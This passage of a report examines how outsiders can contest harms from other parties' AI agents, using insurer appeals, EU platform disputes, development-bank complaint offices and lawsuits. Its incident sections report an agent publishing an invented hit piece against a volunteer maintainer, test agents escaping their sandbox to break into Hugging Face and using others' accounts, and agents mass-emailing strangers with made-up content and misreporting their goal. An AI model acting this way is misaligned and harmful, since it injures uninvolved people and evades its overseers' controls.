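| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Some hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Someone judging by successful appeals would think that the channel worked best for equipment, where it reversed the smallest share of refusals.

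### What a reversal rate says about everyone else

Even if insurers reverse 81 per cent of the refusals that patients appeal, most of the other refusals may have been correct, because patients and doctors choose which ones to appeal. They are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, the treatment matters and the doctor has the paperwork to hand.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports on a random sample of 250 refusals issued by 15 of the largest insurers during one week in 2019. Coding experts read the files, and doctors examined some of the medical records. They estimated that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules.

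In the same year, patients appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. The error rate among refusals that nobody appealed must have been much lower, between about 6 and 14 per cent. The lower figure assumes that every appealed refusal was wrong, which leaves 5.5 of the 13 percentage points of wrong refusals among the 92.5 per cent that nobody appealed. The higher figure assumes that no appealed refusal was wrong.

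The bounds are rough, because the sample was small and covered only one week, while the appeal figures cover all insurers for the whole year. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, since, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied on appeal. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If 13 per cent of the 4.1 million requests refused in 2024 had met the rules, that would be about 530,000 requests, more than the number of refusals insurers reversed for any reason.

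Reversal rates also vary with the kind of care. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the ones appealed, so about 83 per cent of all the refusals stood. For the same month, MedCity News (2026) reports that far fewer appeals succeeded for rehabilitation hospitals (43 per cent) and long-term care hospitals (36 per cent). The inspector general is right that a 95 per cent reversal rate raises concerns about the refusals nobody appealed, but only another random sample could show how many of those were wrong.

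Some of the variation in success rates may come from what happens after an insurer rejects an appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act have no automatic outside medical review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 success rates of 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the marketplaces. The inspector general suggests that insurers look harder at an appeal when they know someone else will check it. The programmes cover different patients and treatments, so this is only one possible reason.

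The 67 per cent figure comes from six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by their membership, so it does not show that appeals got harder after 2024. The new rules also let insurers publish percentages without the underlying counts, so an insurer that reports approving 0 per cent of appeals could have rejected a thousand or received none.

Unlike the workshop's owner, patients in these plans know when they have been refused, because the treatment doesn't go ahead, and they have a doctor who understands the rules and often gets paid only if the appeal succeeds. Even so, nearly nine refusals in ten go unchallenged, so an operator of AI agents should expect to hear from an even smaller share of the outsiders it wrongs.

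### Disputes with social media platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two ways to contest a moderation decision. They can complain to the platform, and they can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Both routes are available whether the platform removed their own post or left up someone else's post that they reported.

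One of the certified bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its remit and contained enough information. By the end of that period it had issued 10,285 decisions, which took an average of 65 days each.

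In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72 per cent, the platform had not supplied the disputed content. When that happens, the centre usually rules for the user by default, without examining the case. If these default rulings count as wins, users won 88 per cent of the decisions. Reviewers saw the content in only 2,907 cases. They disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of these, which is 59 per cent of the cases they reviewed and 14 per cent of the eligible disputes.

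The result depended heavily on what the dispute was about. The last column of the table is estimated from the centre's rounded figures, and some eligible disputes were still undecided.

| Dispute | Eligible | Content reviewed | Platform overruled after review | Overruled after review, as share of eligible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspended account | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% | about 1% |
| Own post removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 15% |
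| Someone else's post left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% | about 27% |

People who objected to somebody else's post did best. One likely reason is that reviewers may be able to open such a post through the link in the complaint if the platform doesn't send it, whereas they can't open a removed post or a closed account. An affected third party has a better chance when the reviewer can get the evidence without the operator's help. The workshop's owner, for example, could send the reviewer the public court notice, but not the agent's log.

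Winning a dispute does not guarantee a remedy either, because the centre's decisions do not bind the platforms. Platforms need only engage with the process in good faith, and the centre says it still doesn't receive consistent information about whether they comply. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had carried out about half of the decisions it had responded to by August 2025. The centre has data only on the disputes that reach it, so its figures cannot show what share of all moderation decisions were reversed.

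In its own appeals process, the blogging site Tumblr approves far more appeals from users it has sanctioned than from people who have reported others. It approved 3,488 appeals from sanctioned users in the second half of 2025, according to *Appeals by Reporters*, published by its parent company, Automattic. Over the same six months, it approved one appeal from somebody who had reported another person's content, rejected 8 and classed 144 as invalid. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists none approved, 2 rejected and 159 invalid for the previous six months.

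"Invalid" mostly meant that the sender was not appealing a decision but, for example, reporting a new post. Only 11 of the 314 submissions in a year were real appeals. People who made reports may have been content with Tumblr's first answers, or may not have known that they could appeal or which form to use.

### Appeals that exist and do not work

A platform that is legally required to offer appeals can still make them hard to use. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had done this on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the reporting forms had unnecessary steps and confusing designs that might put people off. The appeals did not appear to let users explain themselves or attach evidence, which would leave them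 with hardly any process control (the ability to present their case).

Meta disagreed that it had broken the law but negotiated. Its commitments became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and it has four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Reporting an illegal post will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*). Meta will also drop messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer before reporting something.

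These changes should lead more people to file and let them send better evidence, but reviewers may not read it. In the flagging experiment described earlier, a text box made people feel heard before anyone could have read what they wrote. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account bans.

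Instagram and TikTok let people appeal against account bans. In Carolina Are's study of these "dysfunctional" appeals, banned users found them opaque and unjust. The interviews cannot show how often appeals fail, since people who recovered an account quickly had less reason to take part. But the Appeals Centre's figures suggest that the problem affects more than a few users. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the platforms gave it enough material to review fewer than 150. In most of the others, the user can expect a favourable ruling that the platform doesn't have to act on. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

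A person can have a complaint form, a reference number and even a favourable ruling while their account stays closed. An operator of AI agents would have a similar problem if its complaints office could not see an agent's log or write to the firms that received the agent's warnings.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions. Unlike the Appeals Centre's decisions, its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals.

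A person who wants a post restored has little chance of having Meta's Oversight Board hear the case. The Board chooses cases that raise wider questions and uses them to recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to the recommendations but can decline them. A fair assessment of the Board should therefore look mainly at what happened to its 317 recommendations.

The Oversight Board's later five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. In the annual report's breakdown, however, published information proved that Meta had fully implemented only 60 and partly implemented 47, together about a third of the total. Meta had reported progress on another 89. For a further 47, it said that it had done the work, or already did it, but published no proof.

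Some of the changes reached far more people than the rulings did. In one case, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software then removed the cartoon wherever anyone posted it. Restoring one copy would have left the cartoon in the bank. The Board urged Meta to remove an image from the bank as soon as reviewers found that it broke no rules, and to reassess images when users often won appeals against their removal. Meta later introduced a system to catch such errors sooner. An uncorrected entry in the construction company's file on the workshop could cause the same problem.

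Another recommendation led Meta to offer users a short course on its rules after a first minor violation. Those who finish it avoid a penalty on their account. Nearly 3 million people started the course in three months, and more than 80 per cent of them finished. Meta presents it as an alternative to an appeal, so a user who had broken no rule might take the course because it is quicker. That user would avoid the penalty, but Meta would not learn of its mistake.

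### Complaints about development banks' projects

Development banks lend money for dams, roads, power stations and plantations. People living on land that a dam's reservoir will flood have no contract with the bank and did not ask for the dam. In 1992, an independent review led by Bradford Morse found that the World Bank had failed to follow its own resettlement policies when it supported the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. The following year, the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people harmed by Bank projects, and other development banks later opened similar offices.

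These offices are the closest precedent for a channel that serves affected third parties, because anyone who has been harmed can complain without being anybody's customer. One difference is that people who complain to the bank are asking a powerful lender to put pressure on the government or company that builds the dam, whereas the workshop's owner would complain directly to the company that runs the agent.

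The rules about who may complain differ even within the World Bank Group. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, founded in 1999, covers the group's investments in private companies.

| | Inspection Panel | Compliance Advisor Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Mostly loans to governments | Private-sector investments and guarantees |
| Who may complain | Two or more people with a shared concern, or their representative | Anyone who is or may be affected, or their representative |
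| Must they link the harm to a breach of the bank's policies? | Yes | No |
| Must they have raised it with the bank's managers first? | Yes | No |
| What the office can do | Investigate the bank's conduct | Mediate between the parties, or investigate the bank's conduct |

The Panel first screens out complaints that are obviously outside its remit, such as those about how the borrower chose a contractor or about a loan that closed more than 15 months ago. Management then responds to the remaining complaints. The Panel decides whether each one is eligible and recommends for or against an investigation, and the board makes the final decision. Since 2020, a separate service has offered the two sides mediation after the board approves an investigation.

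If the Panel's rules applied to the supplier's case, the workshop's owner would need a second complainant, perhaps an employee whose hours the owner had cut after the cancelled order. The two would first have to find the right manager at the construction company and complain there. They would also have to name a policy that the company had broken, which is impossible if the company has never published rules for its agent's warnings. The Ombudsman's rules suit a small outsider much better. The Ombudsman asks only whether the complaint concerns one of the group's projects, raises environmental or social issues, and comes from someone the project may affect.

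Nobody counts all the people these projects harm, so it is impossible to calculate a repair rate like the one for an agent's false warnings. Even the number of cases that end in a remedy is hard to establish. The offices can easily record a signed agreement or a finding of breach, but neither means that a family got its land back. *Glass Half Full?* (2016), which the Dutch research organisation SOMO published with other campaigning groups, reviewed 758 complaints to such offices and concluded that complainants rarely received an adequate remedy. Some of these groups help people to complain, so they see the failures at first hand but are not neutral.

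Mediation can produce practical help even when the parties disagree about who was to blame. In 2008, former sugar workers in Nicaragua, many with chronic kidney disease, complained to the Ombudsman about a company that had received a loan from the group. The workers and the company agreed to have independent researchers investigate the disease, and the company supported sick workers and their families in the meantime. But mediation requires the company's consent, and a company that expects to have to pay may refuse.

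The World Bank Group's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman can investigate without the company's consent, but it cannot order the bank to compensate anybody. In 2011, fishing communities in Gujarat, India, complained about the Tata Mundra coal power plant, which the group's private-sector lender, the International Finance Corporation, had helped to finance. The Ombudsman found in 2013 that the lender had not properly considered the plant's effects on them. The lender's management disputed much of the report, and the communities sued in the United States. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled that the lender did not have absolute immunity from lawsuits, but lower courts then dismissed the case because it was mainly about events in India.

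An independent body heard the fishers and largely agreed with them. They had a good deal of process control, since their evidence shaped the findings, but this did not get them a remedy. The report did embarrass the lender and give the communities material for their lawsuit, so this was not quite placebo participation. Still, the case shows that an independent reviewer who can only publish findings depends on the organisation under review to act on them.

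Banks sometimes respond to a complaint more drastically than the complainants need. In 2015, the World Bank cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after residents reported that construction workers had sexually abused girls. It also arranged support for victims and later tightened its rules for contractors, which may have protected people elsewhere. But a bank that withdraws its money can no longer press the borrower to repair the damage by threatening to stop the next payment. The same problem arises once the borrower has received or repaid the whole loan.

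Cases fail at several points. People may not know which bank is behind a project, especially if the money came through a local lender. They may complain too early or too late, or about something the office doesn't handle. Some give up during a process that can take years, and some fear reprisals from the company or the government. The offices can keep complainants' names confidential. This protects villagers better than it would protect the workshop, because the construction company could hardly withdraw a warning without knowing whom it was about.

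### Who complains, and who misuses complaints

The people who complain are unrepresentative of those harmed. In 2024, a third of appeals to the Oversight Board came from the United States and Canada, compared with 7 per cent from Central and South Asia and 3 per cent from sub-Saharan Africa. India has more Facebook users than any other country, so the number of users cannot explain the difference. Patients appealed between 1.6 and 19.9 per cent of refusals, depending on their Medicare Advantage insurer. This suggests that the insurer's process, or the doctors who deal with it, may affect appeal rates as much as how badly patients want the treatment.

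Low use by some groups could also mean that an organisation makes fewer mistakes about them, but the figures for nursing-home residents are a reason not to assume this. HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors refused 40 per cent of residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11 per cent of everyone else's. Some of those refusals may have been justified, since the residents already lived in a place that provides care. Residents may also find it hard to appeal without help.

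Organised groups can make up for some of this. Appeals Centre Europe attributes its busiest month, March 2026, partly to strong engagement from user groups. Unlike an individual, who starts from nothing, a group can learn the procedure once and use it many times. A sudden wave of similar complaints could come from a trade association helping forty small suppliers, and an operator might mistake it for an attack.

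Some complaints are attacks. Are has also studied users who believed that hostile people had used the report button to get their accounts removed. They usually could not check this, because platforms don't tell users who reported them. Copyright complaints leave a better record. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a sample of requests to remove online material, most of them sent automatically to Google's search engine. About 4 per cent named material that plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and more than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity. Many of these were probably careless rather than hostile, but losing a page from the search results harms its owner in either case.

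The Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. This protects reviewers' time, but the platform itself decides which complaints are unfounded. If the construction company adopted the same rule and its reviewer kept rejecting the workshop owner's valid complaints, the owner would look like an abuser after the third or fourth attempt. The rule could also penalize people for honest mistakes, since most of the submissions that Tumblr classed as invalid seem to have come from people using the wrong form.

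## What people can do today when someone else's AI agent harms them

A person harmed by someone else's AI agent often has to work out where to complain, whereas insurers, social media platforms and development banks have offices that receive complaints. The person can try the operator, the agent itself, a public authority, a court or the press. Most documented cases come from people with more expertise or fame than an ordinary small business owner.

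### What public documents say about objecting

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents to see how much an ordinary reader could find out about what an agent may do, what it did and what happens when it goes wrong. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They follow a single action through seven stages and argue that accountability fails wherever the connection between stages breaks.

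The table applies their stages to the false warning about the workshop. The numbers show how many of the 63 documents described each stage clearly or partly.

| Stage | Question about the warning | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Permission | Who authorised the agent to warn other firms? | 17 | 38 |
| Action | What tools did it use, and what did it send or change? | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | What record connects the court notice to the emails? | 37 | 23 |
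| Checkpoint | Could anyone have stopped the emails before they went out? | 6 | 40 |
| Validation | Did anything independent of the agent check the match? | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | Who can withdraw the warning and repair the damage? | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | How can the workshop challenge it, and who reviews the challenge? | 1 | 28 |

Only one document clearly described contestation, and it was a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge, which did not concern a working agent. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but they seldom explained how a third party could object.

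The standard for recovery was strict. Retrying a failed task did not count, because it could repeat the harm. Restoring a file might not be enough either, since earlier messages would remain in other people's inboxes.

Shi and DiFranzo stress that they measured only what is public, which may differ from what exists. Researchers writing about how well an agent codes have little reason to describe a complaints process, and none of the 46 papers clearly described contestation. The other 17 documents, a small group, showed the same pattern: 11 clearly described tools and one clearly described contestation. One person did the coding, and the results depend heavily on where that person drew the line between clear and partial descriptions. Counting partial descriptions too raises contestation from 1 document to 29, though it still comes last.

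This caveat matters less to the workshop than to an auditor, because an outsider can hardly use an unpublished procedure. The construction company's staff and customers can ask about it, so it may still help them. Even a published procedure might not work. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that future studies separately establish whether a control is documented, whether it operates during a real action, and whether it changes the outcome.

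### A thank-you email nobody wanted

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received a long email praising his career. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", the name of an Anthropic model. Pike replied with a furious public post.

The email came from AI Village, a project in which the non-profit organisation Sage gives several AI agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal. That week's goal was to "do random acts of kindness". Pike had better information than most affected third parties, because the email disclosed that an AI system had written it and gave the project's web address. Even so, the programmer Willison (2025) noticed in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that some people were angry with Anthropic, which had no part in running the project. Willison then used the project's published logs to work out how the agent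 had come to send the email.

In response to Willison's article, Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, conceded that the team had probably waited too long to tell the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. A month earlier, the project had reported that some of its agents had written about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up information, although many of the addresses did not exist.

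The team therefore already knew that its agents were emailing strangers. At Christmas it also learned that some recipients minded a great deal, and it was publicly criticized. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, had complained by replying to the agents, according to the project's own page about that week, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Van Rossum replied only "Stop." These complaints and the public criticism came within about a day of each other, so nobody can tell which changed the rule.

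The agents had sent hundreds of emails, and the three people known to have objected were all prominent. AI Digest mentions one warm reply, from a person who repairs cane chairs. Its account of the week is an AI-written summary that may contain mistakes, but even if nobody else replied, their silence would be weak evidence of whether they minded. Under their goal, the agents were supposed to count an act only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, but they counted emails sent.

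The new rule protected only future recipients, though past ones had not lost much beyond time. It also relied on the agents to follow it. As Willison points out, the team could have closed the email accounts, but an agent with a web browser could have opened another one elsewhere.

### A blog post attacking a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected a change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the code. The agent responded with a blog post about him, which it linked to in the discussion of the rejected change (Willison, 2026).

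The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh worries less about human readers, who might ask him what had happened, than about an employer's AI system finding the post while screening his job application. Like the workshop, he would then lose something because of a message he had never seen anyone read.

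Shambaugh could reach the agent by writing in the same discussion, but he could not reach anyone who controlled it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers without registering, so no company could look up the owner or switch the agent off. Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if necessary. Researchers have proposed identifiers that would link an agent to its operator.

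The agent apologised in the discussion and in a further post, but the apologies did not repair the harm to Shambaugh. The original post stayed online, and the agent went on proposing changes to other projects.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment, and denied having ordered or read the post. The operator had usually told the agent to answer comments without asking first. After hearing about the criticism, the operator had written only that the agent "should act more professional". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

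This account may be untrue. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an agent. From the outside, he could not tell whether the operator was careless or malicious.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. His request to the operator may have worked because it went directly to the one person who controlled the agent. But the story had spread widely by then, and the operator might have stopped the agent anyway to end the embarrassment.

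### A break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, the company's monitoring detected that a system of autonomous agents had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it.

The company had over 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Safeguards on the commercial AI models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company had to run a freely available model on its own computers, which few victims could have done.

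Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had been taking an internal test of their hacking ability and broke out of the isolated environment to look for the answers. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200.

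OpenAI, the operator, then did more for Hugging Face than most affected third parties could hope for. It joined the forensic investigation, gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence, tightened its testing controls and took the unreleased model involved out of use. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent".

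OpenAI's review also found that its models had used a small number of other people's accounts on other online services. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of those services, some of whom might never have noticed. This is the only one of the three incidents in which an operator searched its own records for people its agents had affected and told them, and it did so after a victim had made the matter public.

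| | Thank-you email | Blog attack | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the outsider found out | The email arrived | The agent posted a link | Own security monitoring |
| Whom they could reach at first | The agent and the project | Only the agent | Law enforcement |
| When the operator became known | Same day | After six days, without a name | Five days after the victim's disclosure |
| What changed | The agents' instructions | The agent's account went inactive | Testing controls, and access to help with defence |

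None of these people used an established complaints procedure. Each went public before the operator responded publicly, though this partly reflects how we know about the incidents, since the press rarely covers errors that an operator quietly corrects after a phone call.

All three also found out about the harm without the operator's help, because they received the message themselves, the agent publicized what it had done, or they had a security team. The workshop's owner found out only when a friendly customer told them.

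### Appealing to the agent or its developer

An outsider may be able to reach only the agent, so what its developer has taught it about treating strangers matters. Claude's constitution asks for the honesty and consideration described earlier, and also tells the model not to harm or deceive outsiders on a principal's behalf and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. If the construction company's agent ran on Claude, the workshop's owner could at least hope that it would answer an email truthfully and perhaps pass the complaint on.

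OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another of the values, minimising harm, can protect outsiders, but users can now override a principle on controlling an agent's side effects.

Neither document gives affected third parties a way to contest what an agent did. Anthropic's constitution describes ways for some instances of Claude inside the company to raise concerns, so the model has a more clearly described way to do this than the people its actions affect.

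An outsider could report misuse to the model's developer, which can cut off a customer that breaks its usage rules. But the outsider would have to know which developer's model the agent used, and the agent in the matplotlib case used models from several developers. Cutting off the construction company also wouldn't remove the false warning from the partner firms' inboxes.

### Complaining to a public authority

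Under Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, even if they have no contract with anybody. This article has applied since 2 August 2026. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act does not require it to settle the dispute. An agent can also make a damaging mistake without anyone having broken the Act.

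Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. These systems include those used in hiring or in judging whether a person can repay a loan. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but this article does not require it to change anything.

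People will probably have to wait to use the right to an explanation, because it depends on the classification of high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for those systems until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even in 2028, the right probably wouldn't help the workshop, because the Act's category for credit checks covers people, and the workshop is a company.

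Europe's older data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals more useful rights. A person can ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and have errors corrected, whether or not they are its customer. The organisation must then pass the correction on to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, and must name those recipients if the person asks. These rights are almost exactly what the workshop needs, but the GDPR does not protect companies, so an incorporated workshop could not use them, though a self-employed joiner with the same problem could.

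American laws on reporting AI incidents do much less for outsiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Members of the public can report these incidents too, but the law covers only those involving deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks or models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A cancelled order for window frames does not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

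Under both laws, the developer reports to the state. Neither law requires the developer to tell the people harmed or gives those people a right to sue for a breach. The laws regulate companies that develop the largest models, so they don't apply to a construction company that merely uses an agent.

Officials can still act for the public under general laws, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. California sued on 16 November, about four months after the break-in.

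California argues that OpenAI misled the public and that its practices endanger people enough to be a "public nuisance", a long-standing legal category. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them. Neither measure would by itself compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July.

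The state's attorney general called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). An official who sees many incidents can look for a pattern, which a single victim usually can't. But an attorney general chooses which cases to bring and is unlikely to choose one about a single supplier's lost credit.

### Suing the operator

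The workshop could sue the construction company. A negligence claim would be difficult, because courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injuries to individuals and some damage to their property and data, but not a company's lost orders.

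Defamation fits better, since the warning made a false and damaging claim about a named firm. A close precedent began in 1976, when the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a contractor in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. A teenager who checked court papers for Dun & Bradstreet had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy filing for the contractor's.

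The contractor's president heard about the report from a bank, telephoned Dun & Bradstreet, and asked for a correction and the subscribers' names. About a week later, Dun & Bradstreet sent the subscribers a correction but would not name them. The contractor, Greenmoss, sued, and a jury awarded it $350,000. The US Supreme Court upheld the award in 1985, nine years after the false report.

So a court can give an outsider a substantial remedy for this kind of error, but too late to save an order. The outcome would also vary from place to place. Many courts protect honest warnings between businesses that share an interest in the subject, unless the sender was malicious or reckless. The construction company would argue that its partners needed to know about defaults, and the workshop might answer that sending warnings without comparing registration numbers is reckless.

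The company would find it harder to blame the agent. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada tried this after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the idea, and the customer got compensation.

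Agency law can also apply to the firm that supplied the software. Job applicants in the United States sued Workday for discrimination over the software it sells to screen applications. Workday replied that it only provided a tool and employers made the decisions. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but the case remains unresolved. Like the workshop, the applicants had no contract with the software firm. But they could rely on a law against discrimination in hiring, and no comparable law forbids an inaccurate warning about a supplier.

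These routes all require a defendant. Shambaugh's attacker published falsehoods under its own agent's name. He might have had a good defamation claim, but for six days he had nobody to sue, and after that he had only an anonymous correspondent.

### How organisations resist

Pi and colleagues studied what happens when people challenge an AI system and the organisation behind it fights back. They found 87 candidate cases through a database of AI incidents, earlier research and the news, and chose 43 that were well documented. In each, identifiable people made specific demands of whoever built, used or governed the system. Most of the cases concern automated decisions, chatbots or surveillance rather than agents that act unsupervised.

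Affected individuals mostly complained or sued after suffering a loss. Campaign groups took on harms spread across many people, while unions, professional associations and employees sometimes objected before any harm occurred. Regulators were also among the challengers, because they can lack the power to enforce their own decisions. For example, several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that they have no jurisdiction over it.

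The researchers identified six ways in which organisations respond. The last column of the table imagines how the construction company might use each one.

| Response | A documented example | What the workshop might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday said that employers made the hiring decisions | "Our software supplier's agent sent it" |
| Deny or play down the harm | An American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | "No one acts on these emails alone" |
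| Restrict who can complain, or where | Arkansas said that people whose home care it had cut must use its own procedures before going to court | "Only registered partners can dispute a warning" |
| Defend the system | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | "The agent makes fewer mistakes than our clerks did" |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret | "We can't discuss how we match firms" |
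| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas made exceptions for individuals while resisting wider changes | "We will look into your case" |

Some of these replies may be true. Pi and colleagues accept that organisations are sometimes right to blame a human user, and the construction company's agent might really make fewer mistakes than its clerks. The cases also come from public sources, so they over-represent disputes in which the organisation resisted, and although they illustrate how organisations resist, they can't be used to estimate how often.

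An operator can repair past losses without preventing future ones, and vice versa. In Arkansas, some people got back pay while the state refused to audit or withdraw the algorithm, though the state later abandoned it. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access before any of the families suing it had won a remedy.

Four disputes ended in the same year they began, including those over Britain's exam grades and the eating-disorder charity's chatbot. In each, the harm was immediate, its cause was clear, and the organisation had an easy alternative, such as using teachers' grades. A dispute over care budgets in Idaho has lasted 14 years. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the people affected argued instead that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a replacement for the formula, which the state had still not finished introducing in 2026.

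Pi and colleagues recommend that challengers copy this tactic and argue about fair procedure, where the organisation's claims about accuracy matter less. But American constitutional rights to a fair procedure bind governments. The Idaho plaintiffs could use them against a state agency, and so could the Houston teachers who contested an algorithm that rated their work. A supplier in a dispute with a private company would need such a right from another law or a contract.

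The workshop's case resembles the disputes that ended quickly in some ways, because the mistake is easy to prove and four emails would correct it. But it lacks the publicity that helped settle those disputes, one of which affected a whole year group of students in Britain. The owner could look for other firms the agent had wrongly reported and complain with them, but only the construction company knows which firms those are.

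## Proposals for building complaint channels into agent systems

A complete complaints channel would have to tell the workshop's owner about the warning, link the warning to the construction company, accept a complaint, prevent further harm in the meantime, have someone independent review the case, repair the damage, and change how the AI agent works. Researchers have proposed ways to do each of these, but mostly one at a time, and there is little evidence of how they would work for affected third parties.

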